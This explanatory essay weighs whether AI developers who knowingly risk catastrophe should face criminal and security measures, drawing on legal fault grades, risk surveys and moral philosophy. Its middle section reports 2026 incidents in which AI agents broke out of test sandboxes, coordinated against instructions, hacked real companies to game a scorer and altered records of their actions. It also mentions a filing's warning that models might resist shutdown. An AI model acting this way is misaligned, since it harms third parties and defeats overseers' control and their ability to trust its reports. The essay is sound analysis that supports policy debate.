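# Should careless catastrophic risk from AI development be met with the tools used against deliberate threats?

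## What are deliberate-threat tools, and how do they differ from safety regulation?

Governments have two main ways of dealing with activities that could kill very large numbers of people. They use deliberate-threat tools against people who want to cause the harm: prohibition with heavy criminal penalties, economic sanctions, denial of supplies, sabotage and sometimes military force. They use safety regulation for activities that are useful but dangerous, such as flying passengers or running a nuclear power station. Safety regulation includes standards, licences, inspections, incident reporting, insurance requirements and liability, which is the legal duty to pay for harm. Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) doesn't fit clearly into either category. Many researchers, and some of the companies that build the most capable systems, think AI could cause a catastrophe that nobody wants. People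 disagree about which tools governments should use on a developer who knows of that danger and carries on.

A bioweapons programme and an AI company might each carry some chance of killing millions. The US statute *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons*, published on govinfo, allows any prison term up to life for anyone who knowingly develops or possesses a biological agent "for use as a weapon", or who attempts or conspires to do so. By contrast, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, raised $81 billion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and ended its first trading day worth about $1.75 trillion, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. In its filing with the US securities regulator, the company had told investors that advanced AI systems could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if people build and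 run them without enough safeguards, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

Everyone in the dispute accepts that a weapons programme is meant to kill people and an AI company is not. They disagree about how much this difference in purpose should count when the possible harm is equally large.

### The two sets of tools side by side

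| | Deliberate-threat tools | Safety regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Signs that someone seeks mass harm, or holds the means for it without a peaceful reason | The activity itself, whatever the operator's motives |
| Burden of proof | In court, prosecutors must prove the act and the state of mind beyond reasonable doubt. For sanctions, sabotage or force, a government acts on its own assessment | An applicant must show that it meets the standard before it gets a licence. In a lawsuit, the injured party must show harm, cause and usually fault |
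| Timing | Before any harm, often at the planning stage | Before harm through licences and inspections, after it through lawsuits and inquiries |
| Severity | Long prison terms, economic isolation, destroyed facilities, deaths in war | Mostly fines, damages, orders to stop or repair, loss of a licence |
| Cooperation | The target hides and resists | The target files reports and admits inspectors, if grudgingly |

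Deliberate-threat tools differ most clearly from safety regulation in what triggers them. The law on biological weapons depends on purpose, so a vaccine laboratory may keep a bacterium that a weapon-maker would be imprisoned for keeping. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, whose text NTI (the Nuclear Threat Initiative) reproduces, likewise exempts agents with a peaceful justification. An AI company easily passes that test. A government that wanted to use deliberate-threat tools on AI would therefore need a different trigger, most likely capability. It would forbid anyone to build a system above some level of power, whatever its purpose.

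Like deliberate-threat tools, safety regulation can apply before anyone gets hurt, as licensing does. It can also carry severe penalties. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) describes Australian workplace manslaughter offences that expose company officers to as much as 25 years in prison when negligence causes a death at work. Darryl Slabe, a lawyer who studies liability for advanced AI, led the introduction of these offences. They are part of an ordinary safety regime, but they apply only after a death, whereas the bioweapons statute applies to a would-be attacker who has hurt nobody.

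The burden of proof is harder to summarise because deliberate-threat tools sit at both extremes. Prosecutors must meet the highest legal standard of proof, while a government that sabotages a foreign laboratory need not prove anything to anyone outside that government. Safety regulators often place the burden on the operator, who holds the evidence. Slabe would apply that arrangement to criminal law. Prosecutors would have to show that a company's AI system caused serious harm, and the company would escape conviction only by proving that it had taken reasonable precautions. Slabe describes this as in substance a negligence offence with the burden of proof reversed. A legislature can therefore combine features of deliberate-threat tools and safety regulation.

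A government may most regret losing the companies' cooperation, since they hold so much of the knowledge about advanced AI. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped from an internal OpenAI test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed its own test runs and disclosed three intrusions it had missed. A company probably wouldn't look for such intrusions, or publish them, if the findings could put its engineers in prison. But these disclosures were voluntary. Slabe cites a legal analysis that the new US state AI laws arguably did not require a report of the Hugging Face break-in, and thinks self-audits and blog posts are not enough to hold anyone to account.

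### Degrees of fault

Criminal law distinguishes several states of mind between wanting a catastrophe and being blameless for one. The usual American reference is the *Model Penal Code*, a template statute from the American Law Institute that many US states have adapted. It sets out four grades of fault.

A person acts *purposely* when causing the result is their "conscious object". A cult acts purposely if it adapts an AI model to design a pathogen that it wants to release. A person acts *knowingly* when aware that the result is "practically certain" to follow, even without wanting it. Suppose a firm sells an automated hacking system to a buyer who has announced that he will use it to attack a hospital's life-support machines. The firm may care only about the fee, but it knows that patients will die.

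*Recklessness* is conscious disregard of a "substantial and unjustifiable risk", where the disregard is a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. An AI developer would be reckless if its own tests showed that its agents break out of containment and could do lethal damage, and it ran them with the safeguards off anyway to keep up with a rival. A person is *negligent* if he should have been aware of such a risk but wasn't, and this failure falls far short of reasonable care. A start-up would be negligent if it released a powerful model without thinking to check whether it gives usable help with nerve agents.

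Recklessness differs from negligence in that the person is aware of the risk. Where a statute defines an offence without naming a state of mind, the Model Penal Code requires at least recklessness by default, so negligence is not enough. Courts deal with negligent harm mostly through civil suits (Ashton, 2021, *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*). Strict liability ranks below all four of the Code's grades of culpability and applies regardless of how careful anyone was.

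The distinction between knowledge and recklessness also matters in the AI dispute. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives", and a colleague put the odds of human extinction from AI above 10%, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). Someone who accepts that estimate and keeps building is not acting knowingly in the Code's sense, because 10% is far below practical certainty. Such a belief could support a finding of recklessness at most.

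It is also hard to determine whether a given risk is "substantial", because the Code sets no numerical threshold. Ashton observes that a fixed threshold would make little sense, since a 0.5% chance of killing someone is far more serious than a 0.5% chance of breaking a window. By the same reasoning, a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all 8.2 billion people alive is hard to call insubstantial, because it amounts to 8.2 million expected deaths. If each run of an automated system carries an independent chance *p* of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is one in a thousand, a developer could truthfully describe each run as very safe, but the chance of at least one disaster in a thousand runs would be about 63%.

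People in the AI debate often say "negligent" when they mean something more serious, or use "negligent" and "reckless" interchangeably. David Krueger, an AI researcher who helped establish the British government's institute for studying AI risks, wrote of "irresponsible, reckless, negligent" deployment in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably final.) In the Code's terms, a developer that has publicly acknowledged the danger can hardly claim that it failed to notice it, so if it is at fault, its fault is closer to recklessness.

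Anthropic's filing is good evidence that the company is aware of the dangers in general, but a warning about advanced AI at large is weaker evidence than an internal estimate that the next training run is dangerous. The company warned that models might "resist shutdown", and that new ones might arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, a specialist in share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies about to list their shares habitually disclose every danger they can think of. Anthropic's warning was more than boilerplate, though, because few if any earlier companies had suggested that their product could lead to human extinction, according to a Reuters report in Hindustan Times, *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*.

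To be reckless, the risk must also be unjustifiable. Anthropic presents its work as a way of reducing the dangers of AI, and cites cures for disease as one of the benefits. Someone who accepts that account could agree that the company knows the risk but deny that it is reckless, while someone who finds the account self-serving will see the company's acknowledgement of the risk as an admission of recklessness. Under the Code's definition, a court must weigh the purpose of the conduct, but the definition includes no guidance on how to weigh a possible cure for cancer against the possibility of extinction.

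### Misuse, accident and structural risk

Grades of fault describe a person's state of mind, but AI policy researchers more often sort risks by how the harm comes about, usually as misuse or accident. *Misuse* is harm from people who use AI unethically, most clearly when they are malicious. An *accident* is harm from a system that behaves in ways nobody intended. Extreme accidents include loss of control, where people can no longer correct or shut down a system that acts against their wishes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that this division leaves out *structural risk*, which is harm that arises because a technology changes the incentives around it or because existing incentives push people into dangerous choices.

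Their main example is a fatal 2018 crash involving an Uber self-driving car. Commentators at first blamed the car's vision system, but investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched the brake off because they feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside competitors' vehicles, and because they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing the unit.

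Misuse always has a wrongdoer, usually the user rather than the developer. An accident has one only if somebody was reckless or negligent. Structural risk can arise without one. As an example, Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the old argument that Europe's railway timetables helped to bring on the First World War by forcing all-or-nothing decisions about mobilisation, even though the trains ran as intended. To test for structural risk, they imagine one actor behaving better and attribute the danger to the situation if it stays about the same.

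Someone who accepts the structural diagnosis, that competition is the root of the problem, can still support heavy penalties if they apply to every developer. Deliberate-threat tools need a specific target, and punishing one company at a time leaves the competition in place. If a government jailed the leaders of one laboratory, its competitors would carry on, perhaps faster. A rule that binds every developer changes the incentives for all of them, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe themselves count the means to "credibly punish noncompliance" among the things that shared norms require.

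Krueger objects to dividing AI risk into "accident" and "misuse". He thinks "accident" lets developers off and "misuse" suggests a kind of villain who hardly exists. He holds that most existential risk from AI is structural, and that the real danger comes from somewhat selfish people who will trade a little existential risk for a large personal benefit. Several people who replied to his post thought he had misread the word "accident". Everyone calls the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant, an accident, and the presidential commission on it assigned plenty of blame. Another reply warned that researchers who don't feel reckless at work may stop listening when they hear of "recklessness risk". The critics seem to be right about ordinary usage, since calling something an accident means that nobody wanted the result and leaves open whether anyone was at fault.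 Krueger's stronger point is that the two categories have no obvious place for a catastrophe that developers foresaw, did not want and risked anyway.

Later classifications partly account for carelessness. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) separates malicious use, competitive races, failures inside organisations, and AI systems that escape control. It adds that a single reckless research team can be as dangerous as a malicious one, for instance by releasing a biology model that others could use to make weapons. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) classifies risks along seven dimensions, including intent, and matches remedies to intent. For intentional harm, it lists identity checks on customers, tighter security, and control of AI as a dual-use technology (one with both civilian and military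 uses). For unintentional harm, it lists better accountability and analysis of what failed. Neither list includes prison sentences or similar penalties for developers.

The EU's AI Act uses the similar-sounding term "systemic risk" differently, to mean large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most powerful general-purpose models, whether or not incentives are to blame. The code of practice for such models names four kinds, which Chin lists as cyber offence, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. A terrorist making a pathogen with a chatbot's help therefore counts as misuse in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's terms and as a systemic risk under the Act.

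### Four answers to the dispute

Advocates of an enforced ban want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all cognitive tasks. Merion West's *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* describes how Krueger now campaigns for this, and OECD's *US Lawmakers Propose Ban and Criminal Penalties for Superintelligent AI Development* (2026) reports that a bill before the US Congress would punish violators with up to 20 years in prison. Advocates of deterrence propose a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which each state threatens to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. Others would regulate AI as a hazardous industry. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) offers model legislation that would make frontier developers, the companies that train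 the most capable general models, pay for any catastrophe they cause, however careful they were. The lightest approach restricts development little and builds resilience, so that hospitals, networks and public institutions can withstand a failure or an attack.

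## How great is the danger, and are AI developers careless about it?

The case for treating AI developers like deliberate threats rests on the claims that advanced AI carries a substantial chance of catastrophe and that developers take far less care than that chance calls for. Justifying a ban on AI development mainly requires the first claim, while justifying punishment for developers requires both. The evidence for the danger is still largely expert opinion. The evidence about developers' care improved greatly in 2026, when AI agents from several companies broke into outside computer systems during tests and the companies had to explain themselves.

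### Expert estimates of the danger

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) is the newest large survey. In late 2025, 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk over three rounds. Between rounds they saw one another's anonymous ratings and reasons and could change their own (the Delphi method). They estimated how likely each risk was to cause various levels of harm over the next five years if companies and governments took no new measures. On average, they gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching the worst level, "catastrophic". They gave "dangerous capabilities", meaning AI systems that can deceive people, attack networks or help to build weapons, a 21.5% chance, with a 95% confidence interval of about 17% to 26%. Even assuming that companies and governments adopted practical safeguards, they still put five risks above 10% and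 all 24 above 5%.

"Catastrophic" here means more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses (less than 6% of Anthropic's value after its first day on the stock market), or civilisation-scale damage to something like democracy. An expert who expected a ruinous cyberattack with no deaths could therefore give the same answer as one who expected an engineered pandemic. Two of the five risks that stayed above 10% were environmental harm and inequality and unemployment, which have little to do with AI escaping human control. Saeri and colleagues caution that the figures summarise beliefs rather than real-world frequencies, and that small changes to the definitions could move a risk across the 10% line. Adding the 24 figures together would also be a mistake, because the categories overlap.

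Estimates of the risk of human extinction are lower and extend further into the future. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The median answer was a 5% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Another group of respondents was asked how likely it was that people's inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome, and their median answer was 10%. This second question was narrower, and a narrower event can't be more likely than the broader one that contains it, so the change in wording alone seems to have doubled the answer.

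In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, specialists and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) debated for months. The specialists' median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, while the superforecasters' was 0.38%. The debate did little to narrow the gap.

Company leaders have mostly sided with the more worried experts. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told a conference in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going very badly. A year later he urged the industry to "slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown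 calls, research group says*.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, argued in 2024 that governments shouldn't base policy on such estimates of extinction risk at all. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire because houses burn down every day, but there are no past AI extinctions to count and no accepted theory from which to derive the odds. The forecasters' record on AI isn't reassuring either. In 2025 an AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters had given this about a 2% chance of happening by 2025, and the specialists about 9%.

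These are good reasons not to rely on any particular figure, but much weaker reasons to treat the danger as negligible, because the true odds could be higher or lower than the estimates, and the Olympiad forecasts were too low. All the estimates above also predate the incidents of 2026.

### What other industries tolerate

Regulators of nuclear power and aviation have had to decide how rare a disaster must be. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses benchmarks of one core-damage accident per 10,000 years of reactor operation and one large early release of radioactive material per 100,000. American and European aviation authorities expect each type of system failure that would destroy an airliner to occur at most about once per billion flight hours. The table converts the AI estimates to the same yearly terms, crudely assuming that the risk is spread evenly over time.

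| Event | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| One airliner flying 3,000 hours a year: a given type of catastrophic system failure (limit) | 1 in 330,000 |
| One US reactor: large early release (benchmark) | 1 in 100,000 |
| One US reactor: core damage (benchmark) | 1 in 10,000 |
| All US reactors, about 95: large early release, if each just meets the benchmark | 1 in 1,000 |
| Human extinction from AI, superforecasters | 1 in 20,000 |
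| Human extinction from AI, specialists in the same tournament | 1 in 2,600 |
| Over a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from dangerous AI capabilities, Delphi panel | 1 in 21 |

The fairest comparison is between the last row and the whole fleet of reactors, since both describe an industry. The Fukushima disaster of 2011 cost more than 20 trillion yen by the Japanese government's estimate, so a bad nuclear accident would also count as catastrophic on the Delphi scale. On that comparison, the experts put the danger from AI at nearly 50 times what the nuclear benchmarks imply. Even the superforecasters, the least alarmed group in the table, put the yearly chance of human extinction from AI at about five times regulators' target for a large release from a single reactor.

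The AI figures are opinions, though, while a nuclear operator calculates its figure from a detailed model of pumps, valves and power supplies, using decades of failure data. But a nuclear operator who told the regulator that nobody could estimate the chance of a meltdown would not get a licence. If the uncertainty about AI is as deep as Narayanan and Kapoor think, it is an odd reason to hold AI to a looser standard than reactors.

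### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could attack computer systems, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately and without internet access, but about 1,200 of them exchanged some 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) attributes these counts to METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into OpenAI's own research network.

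The agents did all this to cheat on a test. Most of them already had the answers and were looking for a way to make an automated scorer accept them. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't run the check they were trying to defeat, so the agents "did all of this for no improvement on evaluation score", according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

OpenAI already used software that reads an agent's written reasoning and flags dangerous plans, but it had not switched it on for these tests. When OpenAI later replayed the episode, it found that the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

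OpenAI had also missed a warning. In late May, a team inside the company saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 5 July, after an outage, security staff opened an incident, but the people in charge didn't grasp that the agents were communicating with one another. They fixed the faults they had found, and testing resumed. By 8 July the agents were back online. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected. On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible, and it said so publicly the next day.

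Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three intrusions, the earliest from April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes them. In one, a model took several hundred rows of data from a real company that had the same name as the fictional target. In another, a model published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. In the third, a model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it recognised that the company was real. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside firm that ran the tests. Neither company had checked every connection beforehand or watched the tests as they ran. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed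 the intrusions.

Meta followed on 5 August. Its model exploited a weakness in another company's service after the same contractor, Irregular, left a test connected to the internet, according to The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In a letter, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's containment, its real-time detection of anomalies, and its rules for who may lower a model's guardrails during a test. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who keeps a running list of these incidents, records that Google's Gemini model entered three companies' systems in May, also during a test by Irregular, and stopped each time after identifying the target as real.

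The entry on Willison's list that is hardest to blame on commercial greed concerns the British government's AI Security Institute, which has no product to sell and exists to study this kind of danger. From 25 to 28 July, days after OpenAI had gone public, the institute tested models after deliberately switching on internet access and switching off the developers' cyber safeguards. In 19 of 122 attempts, agents took actions on the live internet that nobody had approved, some of them aimed at real people. The attacks failed, but the institute had misjudged what the agents would do.

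### What the companies disclosed

Anthropic published its findings six days after identifying the three incidents. It later found a fourth, from January, that its first search had missed, and widened the search to 481 million transcripts. In July the company had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' training, because the models apparently believed they were in a simulation. In September it retracted part of that account, concluding that its models had explained away good evidence that the targets were real, and that it should not have taken their stated beliefs at face value. When Anthropic recreated the worst case, the model responsible took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. Companies rarely publish findings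 so damaging to their own earlier defence.

OpenAI's record is patchier. It commissioned the METR and Redwood analysis and handed over about 1,300 transcripts, which METR called an excellent precedent. But it confined the outside researchers to the events of 7 to 13 July, a limit that the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) criticised in a letter to the company. News broke in September that another group of OpenAI agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters published the story, and that unnamed employees said they had known for weeks.

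On 18 June an OpenAI model got into non-public statistics held by Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the company found out in August but did not tell the government until 10 September, when it emailed a publicly listed address. The model had not reached any personal health records. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand the facts before telling the government, and now thought that was a mistake. He agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not reported it. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that by the time of the inquiry OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

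Google learned of its three intrusions in July and kept quiet until the Wall Street Journal asked in September. Google said the episodes didn't warrant disclosure because the model had done no harm. That may be defensible for each case on its own, but the silence left other developers, who were using the same contractor, without a useful warning. The European Commission plans formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*.

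### Safety policies on paper

A company's written safety policy should show what it has committed to in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) graded the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%.

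Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low marks are to be expected when AI companies are judged by the standards of much older industries, and a company's practice can be better or worse than its policy document. It may be fairer to judge the companies against what they have shown to be feasible. A company that copied the best practice of its competitors on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median.

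Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. The policies use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without specifying how to measure them. Under many of them, the company "may consider" a step such as pausing development, and under several it judges risk relative to what competitors are doing, which would let standards across the industry decline together. Measures against loss of control were mostly descriptions of research the companies hoped to do. The AI industry therefore has no counterpart, even a voluntary one, to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's figure of one in 100,000.

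Outsiders have trouble telling whether a company has crossed a threshold it set for itself. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's February 2026 risk report on the danger of AI speeding up its own development, and found that the evidence did not adequately support the report's conclusion. In November, after 11 weeks with the company's internal data, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and said the company's public risk report of August had understated the acceleration. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's Ajeya Cotra thinks Anthropic has already passed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

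### The developers' defence and the sceptics' doubts

Developers can point to real sacrifices. After the July incident OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold. It now requires the kind of monitoring that was missing in July. Anthropic gave METR the data for the November findings and has signed an agreement that lets METR investigate its intrusions with wide access to transcripts and staff. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the company's heavy redactions because the details would give others "a roadmap" for going faster. That worry is reasonable, but the redactions mean the public has to trust the company on the point where METR found its published account inadequate.

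Anthropic's broader defence is that someone will build powerful AI anyway, so it is better to have careful companies at the frontier than to leave it to careless ones. The argument has some force, and Anthropic's first place in the framework scores gives it modest support. But any developer that thinks itself better than its rivals can make the same argument, and when they all act on it, they produce the race that each says it regrets. The argument also depends on the careful company staying careful under pressure. Amodei's September call for a slowdown, made during the doubling of pace that METR measured, suggests how hard that is for one company acting alone.

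Sceptics doubt that the danger is so great. In their view, a program built to attack computers did so because somebody left a test machine connected to the internet. Irregular said the Meta case involved no "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action", according to Security Affairs' *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing*. Kwon called the Medicare breach "not super-sophisticated". Anthropic's models got in largely through weak passwords and unprotected entry points, and Anthropic believes that none of its incidents would have happened if the tests had been properly sealed off. Nobody died, and a stolen database is very far from the end of humanity. Anthropic also found no sign that its models had aims beyond the exercise or had tried to evade oversight.

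The sceptics are right that none of these incidents demonstrates a path to extinction, and people who cite them as proof of one are overreaching. Configuration errors explain the Meta and Google cases reasonably well, but they explain OpenAI's poorly, because its agents defeated controls that the company had tested, worked together against instructions, and altered records of what they had done. According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), the researchers who studied the OpenAI case think better security controls alone won't prevent a repeat as agents become more capable. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers defied their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results.

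Attributing the failures to poor engineering also offers little comfort. If a future system tried to escape human control, people would rely on sealed test environments, monitors that are switched on, and staff who pass warnings upwards. Each of these failed somewhere in 2026, when the models involved were only trying to pass an exam.

### How much fault the record supports

Nothing in the record points to purpose or knowledge, the two gravest grades of fault in the Model Penal Code.

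Negligence is the safest finding for the incidents themselves. Checking whether a test is connected to the internet and watching an agent built to break into computers are both ordinary precautions. The fact that so many companies made the same mistake is a weak defense, because American courts have accepted since a 1932 case about tugboats without radios that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. Criminal negligence would be harder to prove because the legal standard is higher.

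OpenAI's decision to resume testing in July comes closest to recklessness, since the company had already seen agents get online without permission. But OpenAI says that the people who handled the July outage were not the ones who had seen the message board in May, and didn't understand what that earlier group had seen. A prosecutor would need to find someone who knew about both and approved the restart anyway. But every frontier developer has known since 21 July 2026 what can happen when it runs such agents unwatched, so one that does so now would have great difficulty claiming that it was merely inattentive.

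The more serious accusation is that developers are reckless about catastrophe itself because they keep building more capable systems. They have acknowledged the risk, and the estimates above, though uncertain, put it well beyond what a nuclear regulator would call tolerable. Whether the risk is justifiable remains open, so the evidence makes a serious case for recklessness but doesn't settle it. The weakest point in the companies' defense is that none of them has properly defined how much risk it will accept, which makes it hard for them to show that they weighed this risk and found it worth taking.

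## Does it matter morally whether a catastrophe is intended?

AI developers don't want a catastrophe. How much this should count in their favour depends on whether a government is trying to punish someone or prevent a disaster. Punishment has to take into account why someone acted as he did, but his reasons matter much less for prevention, and mostly as a clue to what he will do next.

### The doctrine of double effect

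The best-known argument that intent matters is the doctrine of double effect. It holds that people may sometimes cause harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even though they may not cause the same harm as a means to that end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* traces it to Thomas Aquinas, who argued that a man may kill an attacker if he means only to save his own life and uses no more force than he needs. The standard modern example compares two bomber pilots who will kill the same number of civilians. The tactical bomber attacks a military target, foreseeing that civilians nearby will die, while the terror bomber attacks civilians to break the enemy's will. Defenders of the doctrine say that only the tactical bomber may go ahead.

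A traditional Catholic version of the doctrine of double effect sets four conditions. The act must be good or neutral in itself, the agent must not will the bad effect, the good effect must not come about through the bad one, and the good must be large enough to make up for the harm. A terrorist with a pathogen fails the second condition because he wants the deaths. An AI developer easily meets most of the conditions, since deaths are not part of its plan and would hurt its business.

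The developer must still meet the fourth condition, and many defenders add a duty to keep the harm as small as possible. The political theorist Michael Walzer argued in 1977 that people who foresee harming others must accept extra risk themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce that harm. A doctor who treated the pain of kidney stones with a lethal dose of morphine couldn't excuse himself by saying that he foresaw the death but didn't intend it. A developer that left its monitoring software off to save time couldn't use that excuse either.

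The doctrine of double effect excuses AI developers less than it seems to. It rules out the terrorist's plan but allows the developer's plan if the benefits are great enough to justify the risk, and it doesn't settle whether they are. In a milder version by the philosopher Warren Quinn, harm takes more benefit to justify when the victims' involvement is part of the plan. A developer would therefore need less benefit than a terrorist to justify the same harm, but a real chance of killing everyone would still be very hard to justify.

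### Is the distinction a mistake?

Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, see no basic moral difference between intended and foreseen harm. Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of killing ten million people and a developer has a 10% chance of killing one million. Each plan carries 100,000 expected deaths, so a consequentialist judging by harm alone would think it equally urgent to prevent either. But the developer may also produce benefits such as new medicines, while the attacker offers nothing that anyone else wants, so a consequentialist can still treat them differently.

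Some of the sharpest attacks on double effect come from philosophers who aren't consequentialists. In *Self-Defense*, Judith Jarvis Thomson (1991) imagines a pilot who asks whether he may bomb a town that contains both a munitions factory and a children's hospital. She thinks it would be very strange to tell him that it depends on which building he would be aiming to destroy, as if he could find the answer by examining his own intentions. She also imagines Alfred, who wants his sick wife dead and buys what he thinks is poison but is in fact the only cure for her illness. Alfred is wicked, but surely he may give it to her. Thomson concludes that a person's intention is irrelevant to whether he may do something, and matters only to how far he is at fault for doing it.

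In his half of Scanlon and Dancy's *Intention and Permissibility*, T. M. Scanlon tries to explain why the doctrine of double effect seems right even if it is mistaken. The rules of war allow deadly force against military targets if the attacker takes due care and the harm is proportionate. Civilians are not military targets, even if killing them would shorten the war, so terror bombing is unjustified whatever the pilot intends. Scanlon thinks people notice that the terror bomber reasons badly and mistake this for what makes the bombing wrong. He therefore separates using a moral principle to decide what to do from using it to criticise how someone decided.

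To decide whether it may start a dangerous training run, a company's board would need to know how likely a disaster is, which precautions would make it less likely, and what the run is good for. The answer shouldn't depend on whether the chief executive hopes to cure cancer or to get rich.

Some philosophers reply that intention does matter morally. McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, points out that many moral beliefs that have lasted across cultures seem to presuppose that intention affects what people may do. Lillehammer (2010), in *Scanlon on Intention and Permissibility*, describes someone who tells your friends a true and embarrassing story about you purely to humiliate you. The aim itself seems to make the act wrong, and looking for a deeper explanation adds nothing.

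Lillehammer seems right about humiliation, because the aim is part of what humiliation is. But someone killed by an engineered plague loses the same thing whether someone released it on purpose or let it leak. Moschella, who defends double effect, reports the philosopher Uwe Steinhoff's view that the intuitive difference disappears once two cases are identical apart from the intention. The two bombers, for example, may seem different because people imagine them behaving differently. His view is hard to prove for every case, but it fits the AI dispute well, where most of the apparent importance of intent comes from what people expect a terrorist or a company to do next.

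In practice, people who accept double effect and people who follow Scanlon judge an AI developer in much the same way. Both ask whether the risk is proportionate and as low as the developer can reasonably make it.

### Punishment has to track blame

Thomson and Scanlon both leave intention a large role in judging people, and punishment involves such judgment. Many people hold that the state condemns a person by punishing them, so punishing someone who isn't to blame is unjust even if it would frighten others into being careful.

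McMahan (2005), in *The Basis of Moral Liability to Defensive Killing*, distinguishes punishment from prevention by separating desert from liability. If someone deserves harm, there is a reason to harm him even when nobody needs to suffer. If he is only *liable* to harm, others don't wrong him by harming him when that is necessary to avert a threat, but they have no reason to do it otherwise. Unlike a prison sentence for a past attack, which rests on desert, an order to halt a dangerous project doesn't depend on anyone deserving to suffer.

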